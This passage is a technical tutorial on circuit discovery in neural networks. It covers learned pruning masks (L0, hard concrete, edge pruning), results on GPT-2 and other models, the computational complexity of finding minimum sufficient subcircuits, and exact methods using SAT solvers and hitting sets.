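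Of all 32 subcircuits, the objective is lowest for {a, b} when λ is below 1, for {a} or {b} when λ is between 1 and 3, and for the empty subcircuit when λ is above 3. The empty subcircuit never outputs 1, so too high a penalty breaks the function. The useful range also depends on how we define the mismatch. If we averaged the squared error over the four inputs instead of summing it, we would get one neuron when λ is between 0.25 and 0.75. A value of λ that works for one network or task is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another.

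The L1 penalty does worse here. Set λ to 2 and suppose that c, d and e have already gone. The cost is then

(2 - m_a - m_b)² + 2(m_a + m_b),

which is lowest when m_a and m_b add up to 1. Masks of 1 and 0 cost exactly as much as two masks of 0.5. Since a and b are duplicates, gradient descent from equal starting values gives 0.5 to each. If we keep only masks above 0.5, both neurons disappear and the subcircuit fails on (1,1).

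When all five masks are free, the L1 penalty also wrongly favors c. A unit of mask on c adds 3 to the score on (1,1), whereas a unit on a adds only 1, so a little of c raises that score with less total mask but causes a small error on (1,0). The penalized loss is lowest at m_c = 2/9, m_d = m_e = 0 and m_a + m_b = 1/3. All the masks are below 0.5, so rounding removes every neuron. A lower threshold doesn't help if m_a = m_b, because c then has the highest mask, and {c}, {a, c} and {a, b, c} all fail.

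One partial remedy is to penalise mask values between 0 and 1. *S^3martCirc* (2026) adds a penalty of ½|v(1 - v)| for every mask value v, which is 0 when v is 0 or 1 and largest when v is 0.5. This would favour masks of 1 and 0 for the duplicates over two masks of 0.5.

### Making the count trainable

Louizos and colleagues made the L0 penalty trainable by making the masks random. Each neuron is kept with probability p_i, independently of the others. The expected number of neurons kept is then the sum of the p_i, which is differentiable in each p_i, and the mismatch is averaged over the random masks.

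Random switches penalise intermediate probabilities without an extra term. With λ = 2 again and c, d and e removed, if a and b are each on half the time, the expected error is 1.5 and the expected penalty is 2, for a total of 3.5. Always keeping one and removing the other gives a total of 3. In general, the expected total is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so at least one best setting has every probability at 0 or 1.

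But the same property brings back the problem with c and d. If both are on with probability 0.9, a random draw that switches one off will usually leave the other on, which causes a large error, so following the slope raises both probabilities. Whether a cancelling pair survives can therefore depend on the starting probabilities. When we follow the exact slope at λ = 2 and every probability starts near 0.9, the search ends at {a, c, d} or {b, c, d}, where single deletion also stops. When they start near 0.5, the search switches c and d off and ends with one neuron. In both cases, a and b need slightly different starting values, or some noise, to break the tie.

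#### The hard concrete distribution

A switch that is only ever on or off gives no slope to pass back through the network. Louizos and colleagues replaced it with a random mask that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also fall in between. Each neuron has one trainable number θ_i, and each draw takes four steps:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 - u)) + θ_i)/β), where sigmoid is the logistic function.
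3. Stretch s to 1.2s - 0.1, which lies between -0.1 and 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The result follows what they call the hard concrete distribution. The constant β controls how strongly the draws cluster at the ends, and they set it to 2/3. When θ_i is 0, the mask is then exactly 0 about 17% of the time, exactly 1 about 17% of the time, and in between otherwise. The chance that it isn't 0 has a simple formula,

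P(m_i ≠ 0) = sigmoid(θ_i + β log 11),

and the sum of these chances takes the place of the L0 count. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on θ_i, so ordinary gradient descent can train θ_i. After training, they drop the randomness and use 1.2 × sigmoid(θ_i) - 0.1, clipped in the same way, which is exactly 0 once θ_i falls below about -2.4.

Louizos and colleagues tested this on an MLP that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. With the same λ for every layer, the network kept 219 inputs and 214 and 100 hidden neurons, at an error of 1.4%. The last hidden layer kept all 100 neurons because the penalty counted weights, and masks nearer the input control more weights. With a separate λ for each layer, the network kept 266 inputs and 88 and 33 hidden neurons, at an error of 1.8%. Penalizing every neuron equally, however many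 weights it has, is therefore a better way to minimize the number of neurons. They trained the weights along with the masks, so their small networks are not subcircuits of an already trained network.

#### Other ways to get a slope

Li and Janson proposed a different way of drawing the masks in 2024, called uniform gradient sampling. If p is the current probability of keeping a connection, its mask is

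- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability p(1 - p),
- exactly 1, with probability p - ½p(1 - p),
- exactly 0, the rest of the time.

At p = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are fractional, compared with only 9% at p = 0.9, so the fractional draws concentrate on connections that are still undecided. Only these draws contribute a slope for the mismatch. Spreading them evenly between 0 and 1 is useful because the average slope of the loss over that range is exactly the difference in loss between keeping the connection and removing it. The slope at any single mask value can mislead, just as saturation can make attribution scores misleading.

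For the task of naming the person who receives an object, their method found a circuit in GPT-2 Small with 385 connections and a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest comparable circuit from the deletion search by Conmy and colleagues had about twice as many connections. Uniform sampling also did better than hard concrete masks at every circuit size on the two tasks they tried. Training the masks can also fit the best constants for removed parts at the same time, whereas a deletion search would have to refit them for every candidate.

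A third approach keeps the masks at exactly 0 or 1 throughout training. Each neuron has a hidden number, and its mask is 1 if that number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This step function has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so the backward pass substitutes a different slope, which is called a straight-through estimate. *SafeSeek* uses a slope of 1, while other methods use the slope of a smooth curve that resembles the step. Because the masks are never fractional, training always runs a real subcircuit and nothing needs rounding afterwards. However, Louizos and colleagues note that the substituted slopes are biased, so following them may not lower the true objective.

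### Raising the penalty and rounding the masks

A strong penalty at the start can switch off useful neurons before the masks have time to separate. Most methods therefore begin gently. *S^3martCirc* first looks only for important parts during a warm-up phase, then also tries to work out each part's role.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, set a target for the fraction of connections to remove and let the penalty adjust itself. If s is the fraction removed so far and t is the current target, their penalty is

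λ1(t - s) + λ2(t - s)².

Gradient descent lowers the total loss by changing the masks, while gradient ascent raises λ1 and λ2 as long as the masks miss the target. In their GPT-2 runs, Bhaskar and colleagues raise the target t steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so for very small circuits the researchers set t above 1, which no circuit can reach.

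They also found that masks on connections alone had trouble reaching very small circuits. They added a second mask for each component, which multiplies the masks on all its outgoing connections, so that one change can remove many connections at once. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends the idea by jointly training masks on whole blocks, attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a plain MLP, the equivalent is one mask per layer and one per neuron, or one per neuron and one per connection.

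After training, some masks still lie between 0 and 1, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 may keep too many or too few. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average of all the masks as the fraction to keep, then use binary search to find the threshold that keeps that fraction. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding changes the network that training optimised, so we have to run the faithfulness test again afterwards.

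### How small the circuits get

Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method with two others on GPT-2 Small, again on the task of naming the person who receives an object. Each method removed 96.6% of the connections, and each run used one H100 graphics processor. The table gives the running times and the KL divergence of each resulting circuit from the full model.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
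|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion search by Conmy and colleagues | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Gradient ranking | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Learned masks | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

The time needed to learn masks hardly changes with the number of examples, because the number of training steps is fixed and each step uses a batch of 32. A deletion search, by contrast, runs every example for every connection it tests. On simpler tasks, with one sentence template or only two plausible answers, the three methods were much closer.

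Bhaskar and colleagues also tested their masks on two small transformers whose correct circuits were known because a compiler had built the models from written programs. The masks recovered both circuits exactly. In CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, they found a circuit that used 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections. The circuit evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. That run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

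#### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then pruned these models and ordinary dense ones to find circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. When a sparse and a dense model predicted the Python code equally well, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full.

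Their pruning method uses masks of exactly 0 or 1, and training uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the slope of the step function. The loss is the task error plus a small penalty for each part kept. They hold removed parts at their average values. After training, they search for the number of parts that just reaches a target error of 0.15, since the number left after training can be far from it. They also tried hard concrete masks, which did no better.

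The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size comes from training the networks to be sparse. The pruning method was the same for sparse and dense networks, so we shouldn't expect it to shrink the circuits of an existing dense network by that much. Training a sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense one of similar ability.

Two details of the pruning weaken the connection between the circuit and the original network. The loss compares the circuit's outputs with the correct answers, so a circuit can score well by being right where the full network is wrong. Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the final outputs after pruning to improve the fit, though they are unsure about this step. In the example network, doubling the score of {a} and adding 0.5 gives exactly the original scores, so the rescaled circuit would pass the strictest test on z even though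 b's contribution is missing.

#### Retraining around each cut

*Circuit Condensation* gets still smaller circuits by retraining the network during the search. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by integrated gradients.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones, so that the cut network's output matches the original model's.
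4. Keep the cut if accuracy stays within 0.05 of the starting level and the model's ability to predict other text gets at most 5% worse. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

The paper tests four behaviours in each of eight language models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, its circuits were smaller than those from a gradient ranking of the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. Without retraining, the same search found larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4, so almost all of the gain comes from changing the weights.

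The objection to retraining is that, as with pruning for storage, it changes the network being explained, so a small circuit in the retrained network is not a subcircuit of the original. In the example network with an L0 penalty of 0.5, the subcircuit {a, b} has the lowest penalized loss, but if retraining can double a's outgoing weight, a alone has a lower one.

In *Circuit Condensation*, the small circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples across 96 runs, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. Nearly all the connections they kept also ranked high in the original model. But the retrained models were about 9% worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The reported sizes also leave out the adapter and everything inside each MLP block, which the method treats as a single unit. The method suits someone who wants a small network that behaves much like the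 original, but as an explanation of what the original does, the small circuit is a hypothesis that should be tested on the original weights.

The paper also tried training masks and adapter together, without the rounds of cutting. In 20 of the 32 combinations, none of the settings tested gave a circuit that kept both the behaviour and the model's general ability. In five of the other 12, joint training found a smaller circuit than the rounds did, once with 5 connections instead of 58. The paper tested only 5 to 16 settings per combination, so a wider search might find more.

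### Masks or deletion

For a small MLP, deletion is simpler and usually good enough. Learned masks make more sense when there are many parts to choose from, many examples to satisfy, or groups that can only be removed together. Even one pass of single deletions has to test every neuron on the full set of examples, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues needed 3,000 training steps on small batches.

Tuning offsets part of that saving. A deletion search needs an order and a faithfulness test. Mask training also needs a penalty weight, a schedule, a learning rate, starting values and a rounding rule, and a poor choice can leave far too many neurons or none. Gao and colleagues used an automatic tuner that made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Results were poor in the early runs and improved dramatically towards the end. The total time can therefore be hundreds of times that of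 a single run.

Learned masks also vary more between runs than their quality scores do. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their search with 12 random starts on each of three tasks. The circuits for each task had almost the same size and faithfulness, but any two of them typically shared only 50% to 70% of the connections found in either. In the example network, one run may return {a} and another {b}, which are equally good but share no neurons. Deletion gives the same answer every time if the order is fixed, but the order is often arbitrary. Gradient rankings can also give different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that changing only the names in the test sentences changed the circuits that a gradient ranking produced. Whichever method we use, several runs are worth the compute, and the neurons that appear in all of them are the safest basis for an explanation.

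Rounded masks usually leave something to remove. Gao and colleagues had to take out leftover parts by hand before they could interpret their circuits. *Circuit Condensation* tested every subset of its 19 smallest circuits and found that eight contained a smaller one that still worked. In the worst case, 3 of 12 connections were enough. A deletion pass after rounding is therefore a sensible default:

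```
LEARN, ROUND, DELETE
train the masks, raising the penalty gradually
rank the neurons by their final masks, highest first
C = the empty subcircuit
while C fails the faithfulness test:
    add the next neuron in the ranking to C
run repeated passes of single deletions on C, lowest mask first
try removing pairs
```

This procedure doesn't need a good threshold, and it recovers even from the poor L1 result on the example network. The ranking there starts with c, followed by a and b, and the subcircuit first passes when d is added, giving {a, b, c, d}. Single deletions then remove a, and the pair step removes c and d, leaving {b}.

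The deletion pass also bases the final choice of neurons on the real faithfulness test. Mask training minimises a smooth substitute for that test, such as squared error, which can favour a different set of neurons. With λ below 1, the masks keep both a and b to match the score exactly, even if the test requires only the same decisions. If a network has 86,016 neurons and the masks cut it to 200, repeated passes over those 200 take at most 20,100 tests.

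Those tests should use inputs held out from mask training. Gradient descent can fit thousands of masks to the quirks of a few hundred examples, and a circuit may pass on those same examples because of this overfitting. Bhaskar and colleagues split each dataset into separate training, tuning and test sets, and noted that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the examples used to find them.

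## Finding the smallest subcircuit

Deletion passes, gradient rankings and trained masks can return a small subcircuit, but none of them can rule out a smaller one elsewhere in the network. In the example network, we can find the smallest by testing all 32 subcircuits. Large networks have too many to test, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm finds the smallest for every MLP unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

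### Two levels of difficulty

An algorithm is fast here if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a fast algorithm can check, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. One question in NP is "Does this network have a sufficient subcircuit of at most u neurons on the input x?" The evidence is the subcircuit, and checking it takes one run on x.

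A question is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the question about one input is NP-complete.

For global sufficiency, the question is whether some subcircuit of at most u neurons matches the network on every input. The subcircuit alone is no longer evidence that we can check quickly, because a network with 100 binary inputs has 2^100 possible input combinations. Questions about whether some choice works in every possible case make up the class Σ2p (read "sigma-two-p"). The global question is Σ2p-complete, so it is as hard as any question in that class. Σ2p contains all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger.

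One of the known Σ2p-complete problems that Adolfi and colleagues use in their proofs shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of terms, each of which requires up to three variables to have particular values. The formula is always true because, on every input, at least one term holds. The problem is to decide whether some k of the terms are enough to keep it always true. This translates into an MLP with one hidden neuron per term and an output of 1 if any term holds. The full network always outputs 1, so a subcircuit is globally sufficient exactly when, on every input, at least one of the terms it keeps holds. A search has to choose which terms to keep and also check that no input makes all of them false.

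### A network that hides a triangle

We can prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Adolfi and colleagues start from CLIQUE, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other. For example, suppose k = 3 and the graph has vertices 1 to 4 and edges 12, 13, 23 and 34. The answer is yes, because vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle.

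The proof turns this graph into an MLP with 10 neurons in four layers, and every connection it uses has a weight of 1:

- one input neuron
- four vertex neurons, v1 to v4, which each copy the input
- four edge neurons, which each compute ReLU(v_i + v_j - 1) from the two vertices they join, so an edge neuron is 1 only if both of its vertices are 1
- one output neuron, which adds up the edge neurons with a bias of -2 and outputs 1 if the result is above 0

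On the input 1, all the vertex and edge neurons are 1, the score is 4 - 2 = 2, and the output is 1. With removed neurons set to 0, a sufficient subcircuit needs at least three active edge neurons, and each of those needs both of its vertex neurons.

| Edge neurons kept | Vertex neurons they need | Score | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 23 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 12, 13, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 9 |
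| 12, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 13, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 9 |
| all four | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 10 |

The totals include the input and output neurons. The minimum has 8 neurons, and its vertex neurons spell out the triangle.

The same construction works for any graph and any k. The output neuron gets a bias of -(k(k - 1)/2 - 1), so the subcircuit needs k(k - 1)/2 active edge neurons. Fewer than k vertices have fewer edges than that between them, so the subcircuit also needs at least k vertex neurons. If we allow k(k - 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, the subcircuit can include exactly k vertex neurons, and those vertices have enough edges between them only if every pair is joined. So such a subcircuit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k. Building the network takes little time, so a fast method for finding minimum subcircuits would also give a fast method for finding cliques.

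The triangle network also shows how deletion can miss the smallest subcircuit. A single pass always keeps vertex neurons v1, v2 and v3. If it tries to delete v4 or edge neuron 34 before edge neurons 12, 13 and 23, it ends with the triangle. If it tries one of those three edge neurons before both v4 and 34, it deletes that neuron and ends with 9 neurons, none of which it can remove. A random order finds the triangle two times in five.

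All the weights in this example are positive, so adding a neuron never lowers the score, and the test on the input 1 is monotonic. Each 9-neuron circuit in the table is subset-minimal, as guaranteed for monotonic tests, but none is a minimum, and cancelling neurons aren't the cause. Monotonicity makes subset-minimal circuits easy to find, but finding a minimum circuit is still NP-hard.

### What doesn't make it easier

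The clique network has only four layers, one input, one output and weights of 1, so the problem is NP-hard even for shallow networks with tiny inputs. The difficulty lies in choosing among exponentially many subcircuits, not in the choice of input. Adolfi and colleagues point out that zero weights on the input lines and suitable biases would give the same hidden values for every input. The clique network also shows that the global question is NP-hard with a single binary input, because every subcircuit outputs 0 on the input 0. The stronger Σ2p result requires networks with many inputs.

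#### Looking only for tiny circuits

We can search for a circuit of six neurons by trying every group of six, but a set of 86,016 neurons has about 5.6 × 10^26 such groups. In general, this search takes time proportional to about n^u, where n is the number of neurons in the network and u is the number in the circuit, so doubling the size of the network multiplies the time by about 2^u.

A fixed-parameter algorithm would avoid this by running in time f(u) × n^c, where c is the same for every u. The factor f(u) may be very large, but doubling the network always multiplies the time by the same amount. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. FPT contains the problems that have fixed-parameter algorithms, and W[1] contains the problems that we can convert into CLIQUE without k growing with the size of the input. The result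 holds even if f can also depend on the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and its largest bias.

Fixed-parameter algorithms exist if f can depend on the total number of neurons, or on depth and width together. But those quantities limit the size of the whole network, so even trying all 2^n subcircuits counts as one.

#### Settling for nearly the smallest

Approximation is also hard, which we can see from an even simpler network built on the same four-vertex graph. It has one hidden neuron per vertex and one output per edge. Each hidden neuron copies the input, and each output is 1 if at least one of its edge's two vertices is on. On the input 1, the full network outputs four 1s. A subcircuit matches this output if and only if its vertices touch every edge, which makes them a vertex cover. The smallest vertex covers here are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

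The number of hidden neurons equals the size of the cover, so a subcircuit within 1% of the minimum size would give a vertex cover within 1% of the smallest. Unless P = NP, fast algorithms can't get arbitrarily close to the smallest vertex cover, so they can't get arbitrarily close to the smallest sufficient subcircuit either. This doesn't rule out a fast method that always stays within some fixed factor of the minimum, such as two.

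Adolfi and colleagues also start from vertex cover but use a five-layer network with a single output. Their proof assumes that whenever a neuron is kept, at least one of the neurons feeding it is kept too. If removed neurons are set to 0, this has to be an explicit rule, because the vertex neurons in their network are already 0 on the test input and could otherwise all be removed. The one-layer version doesn't need the rule.

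Getting an additive guarantee, such as "at most five neurons more than the minimum", is no easier than finding the exact minimum. If a method had this guarantee, we could run it on six copies of a network placed side by side, with a shared input and separate outputs. The result would have at most five surplus neurons across the six copies, so at least one copy would have none, and the neurons kept in that copy would form a minimum subcircuit.

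Adolfi and colleagues also consider three kinds of algorithms that may sometimes fail: those that are always fast but wrong on a small number of cases, those that are always fast and, with high probability, right, and those that are always right and, with high probability, fast. They report that finding the smallest subcircuit is intractable for these too.

The last variation is counting the sufficient subcircuits. The example network has 12 out of 32 possible subcircuits and the triangle network has 7 out of 256, but both counts came from enumerating the possibilities.

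| Question about sufficient subcircuits | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find one with a known breaking point, on one input | Fast |
| Is there one with at most u neurons, on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one with at most u neurons, on every input? | Σ2p-complete |
| How many are there? | #P-complete |

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to questions in NP. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any question in NP, since a count above 0 means the answer is yes.

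### What this means for trained networks

These worst-case theorems show that, under their assumptions, no method is both fast and correct on every MLP. The proofs build networks whose weights encode an arbitrary graph, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such weights. Trained networks are a tiny and unusual fraction of possible networks, so a method could fail on most of them and still succeed on all the networks that people train.

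Some evidence suggests that small circuits can be easy to find in trained networks. Weight size alone was enough to find the 10-connection circuit in He and colleagues' graph network, which training had made sparse. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also help, because a heuristic has more chances to find a sufficient circuit when the network contains many. But the extra circuits are also rival explanations of the same behaviour.

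However, nobody has proved that the smallest subcircuit is easy to find in trained networks. If a fast search returns 40 neurons from a large network, the smallest circuit has at most 40 neurons, but repeating the search can't prove that it has no fewer. That requires a separate proof, which may be feasible for a particular network even though no fast general method exists.

The gap between NP and Σ2p also matters for trained networks. Searching for a subcircuit that works on a list of examples is easier than searching for one that works on every input, so success on the examples, even with a proven minimum, is little evidence of how the subcircuit behaves on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues connect this gap to cases in which a simplified circuit seems to explain a network but fails on inputs outside the test.

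### The assumptions behind the results

#### P and NP

The NP-hardness results rule out a fast method only if P differs from NP, which is unproven. If P = NP, then Σ2p also equals P, and there would be a fast algorithm, at least in theory, even for finding the global minimum.

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives two main reasons to believe that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, which the post describes as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The second, which it describes as more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The conjectured minimum running times for 3SUM (finding three numbers that add up to 0) and APSP (finding all shortest paths in a network) never had this second kind of support,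 and new algorithms beat both in October 2026.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The fixed-parameter results need a stronger assumption, that FPT differs from W[1]. Until recently, this followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns the problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "x is true or y is false". The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Under ETH, there is a fixed c above 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

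ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its AI, and Anthropic followed with its own. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, apart from factors that grow much more slowly, as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

This exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c above 0. Fortnow notes that this doesn't make the consequences researchers had derived from ETH false, though it removes one argument for them.

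Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so FPT = M[1]. Whether FPT ≠ W[1] is still open, because nobody has shown that subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, such as the new ones, lead to a fixed-parameter algorithm for CLIQUE.

Three kinds of support remain:

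- Nobody has found an algorithm for CLIQUE that runs in time f(k) × n^c, and such an algorithm would make every problem in W[1] fixed-parameter tractable. Molter compares the role of this assumption in its field to that of P ≠ NP.
- FPT ≠ W[1] follows from a hypothesis that Szeider proposed after the refutation. It concerns a k-by-k grid of vertices and asks for a clique with one vertex in each row. There are k^k ways to choose the vertices, or 2^(k log k) if we take logarithms to base 2, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm reduces the exponent to o(k log k), meaning a quantity that becomes negligible next to k log k as k grows.
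- The new 3-SAT algorithms aren't known to break this grid hypothesis, because translating the grid problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables or makes the clauses too long.

The grid hypothesis gives only modest support for the assumption it implies, because it is unproved and stronger than that assumption. The NP-hardness results would still hold if FPT equaled W[1]. P = NP would imply FPT = W[1], but not the reverse.

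#### How slow an exact search has to be

ETH also ruled out finding a clique of size k in time f(k) × n^(o(k)), so trying every group of k vertices was close to the best possible. In the clique network, a circuit of u neurons corresponds to a clique of about √(2u) vertices. ETH therefore implied that the exponent of n in an exact subcircuit search had to grow at least in proportion to √u. FPT ≠ W[1] alone implies only that no fixed exponent works for every u. Szeider's grid hypothesis restores the lower bound proportional to √u.

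A second kind of bound concerns the total number of neurons. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves general SAT, where clauses can have any length, in time 2^(L^(1-ε)) for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms don't reduce the exponent by a polynomial factor, so they don't contradict it. The paper shows that most bounds based on ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, ETH ruled out 2^(o(n)) time for vertex cover on n vertices, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.99).

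The one-layer network for vertex cover has one hidden neuron per vertex, so the same bound applies to finding its minimum subcircuit. Some exact method may be faster than trying all 2^n subcircuits, but under this hypothesis none runs in 2^(n^0.99) time on every network.

| Statement about exact search | Assumption that supports it now |
|---|---|
| No algorithm takes time n^c | P ≠ NP |
| No algorithm takes time f(u) × n^c | FPT ≠ W[1] |
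| The exponent of n grows at least like √u | Szeider's grid hypothesis |
| No algorithm takes time 2^(n^0.99) | Satisfiability Hypothesis |

The refutation of ETH doesn't make any practical search faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm is an exhaustive search until the formula reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

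### Exact methods for small networks

For a network with a few dozen removable neurons, it can be realistic to find the smallest subcircuit and prove that it is the smallest. There are three methods, and the choice among them depends mainly on how long each faithfulness test takes and whether the test is monotonic.

#### Trying subcircuits in order of size

The simplest exact method tests the empty subcircuit, then all single neurons, then all pairs, and so on. The first subcircuit that passes is a minimum, because every smaller one has already failed. This works with any faithfulness test, monotonic or not. On the example network with removed neurons set to 0, it needs two tests, since the empty subcircuit fails and {a} passes.

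With 31 removable neurons, there are 4,992 subcircuits of up to three neurons to test, and 942,649 of up to six. But to prove that a 17-neuron circuit is a minimum, we have to rule out all the smaller ones, about 1.4 billion of them. If the test is monotonic, we only need to check the 16-neuron subcircuits, about 300 million of them, because if a smaller subcircuit passed, so would any 16-neuron subcircuit that contained it.

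At a thousand tests a second, 1.4 billion tests take 16 days. But a test that covers a continuous region is far slower. In the digit-network experiment by Hadad and colleagues, one pass of deletions with the robust removal rule took 715 seconds on average, or about 23 seconds per neuron tested. At that speed, even the 300 million tests would take more than 200 years.

#### Translating the problem into SAT

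Because the question about one input is in NP, we can translate it into a SAT formula of manageable size and give it to a SAT solver. Adolfi and colleagues see this as a practical advantage of the local problem, because researchers have spent decades developing heuristics for SAT. Modern solvers often do well on large formulas, although they still take exponential time in the worst case.

The formula has one variable per removable neuron, which is true if we keep the neuron. In the example network, with removed neurons at 0 and the input (1,1), the subcircuit has to satisfy

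a + b + 3c - 3d - 0.5 > 0,

where each letter is now 1 if we keep the neuron and 0 if we don't. Neuron e doesn't appear, because it is never active. Three clauses express the same condition:

- c or not d
- a or b or c
- a or b or not d

On the input (1,0), the score 3c - 3d - 0.5 must be 0 or less, which adds the clause "d or not c". The other two inputs add no clauses, because every subcircuit gives the right answer on them. Together, the four clauses require that c and d are either both in or both out, and that at least one of a and b is in. Since e can be in or out, this gives the 12 sufficient subcircuits.

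We then add a limit on the number of true variables. With a limit of 0 the clauses contradict each other, and with a limit of 1 the solver finds {a} or {b}. The contradiction at 0 proves that one neuron is the minimum. In a larger network we can find the smallest limit that has a solution by binary search, or use a MaxSAT solver, which searches directly for the solution with the fewest neurons.

In deeper networks, the value of a neuron in the second hidden layer depends on which first-layer neurons we keep, so the formula needs extra variables for that value on every test input. The formula also has to express the arithmetic of the weights, which may be easier in integer programming than in SAT. Its size grows with the number of neurons, connections and test inputs.

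A single SAT formula of reasonable size generally can't express "for every input". But we can build up the list of inputs as needed, if we have a tool that finds an input on which a given candidate fails:

1. Find a minimum subcircuit for the inputs on the list.
2. Look for an input on which it fails the test.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the list for the example network contains only (1,1). The solver may return {c}, which scores 2.5 on that input. The check finds that {c} fails on (1,0), so we add (1,0) to the list. The solver then returns {a} or {b}, either of which passes on every input. The result is a global minimum, because any smaller globally sufficient subcircuit would also have passed on the listed inputs, and the solver would have found it. In the worst case, the list may have to include an enormous number of inputs.

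#### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues instead collect blocking sets of neurons. A subcircuit that leaves out every neuron in a blocking set fails the test, so any sufficient subcircuit must contain at least one neuron from each blocking set. Adolfi and colleagues call these sets necessary circuits.

If the test is monotonic, we can check whether a set of neurons is a blocking set with a single run. We remove the set from the whole network and test what remains. If that fails, every subcircuit that contains none of those neurons also fails, because it is part of what remains.

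A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotonic test, the minimum subcircuits are exactly the smallest hitting sets for the collection of all blocking sets. If a subcircuit C contains no neuron from some blocking set, it fails by definition. Conversely, if C fails, then by monotonicity no subcircuit of C can pass, so the neurons outside C form a blocking set that C does not hit. C therefore passes exactly when it hits every blocking set. Likewise, a smallest hitting set for the collection of all sufficient subcircuits is a smallest blocking set.

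The algorithm looks for small blocking sets first:

```
HITTING-SET SEARCH (needs a monotonic test)
blocking = an empty collection
for t = 1, 2, ..., t_max:
    for each set S of t removable neurons
            that contains no set already in blocking:
        if the network without S fails: add S to blocking
    C = a smallest set that hits every set in blocking
    if C passes: return C, which is a minimum
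return C as a lower bound on size
```

Every sufficient subcircuit must hit all the blocking sets found so far, so none can be smaller than C. If C passes, it is a minimum. If it doesn't, its size is still a lower bound, which improves as the search finds more blocking sets. With t_max equal to the number of removable neurons, the algorithm always reaches the minimum.

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, so the hardness results still apply to this method. But the hitting-set step doesn't run the neural network, and existing solvers are often fast on it. The slow tests are the ones that find blocking sets, and tests within a round can run in parallel. For 31 neurons, there are at most 4,991 sets of up to three neurons to test.

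In the example network, suppose each removed neuron can independently take any value it can reach, so the test is monotonic. Removing a, b, c or d on its own makes the network fail, while removing e does not. The blocking sets are therefore {a}, {b}, {c} and {d}, and the answer must include all four neurons. The set {a, b, c, d} passes, so the algorithm stops after six tests, having proved that this set is the minimum.

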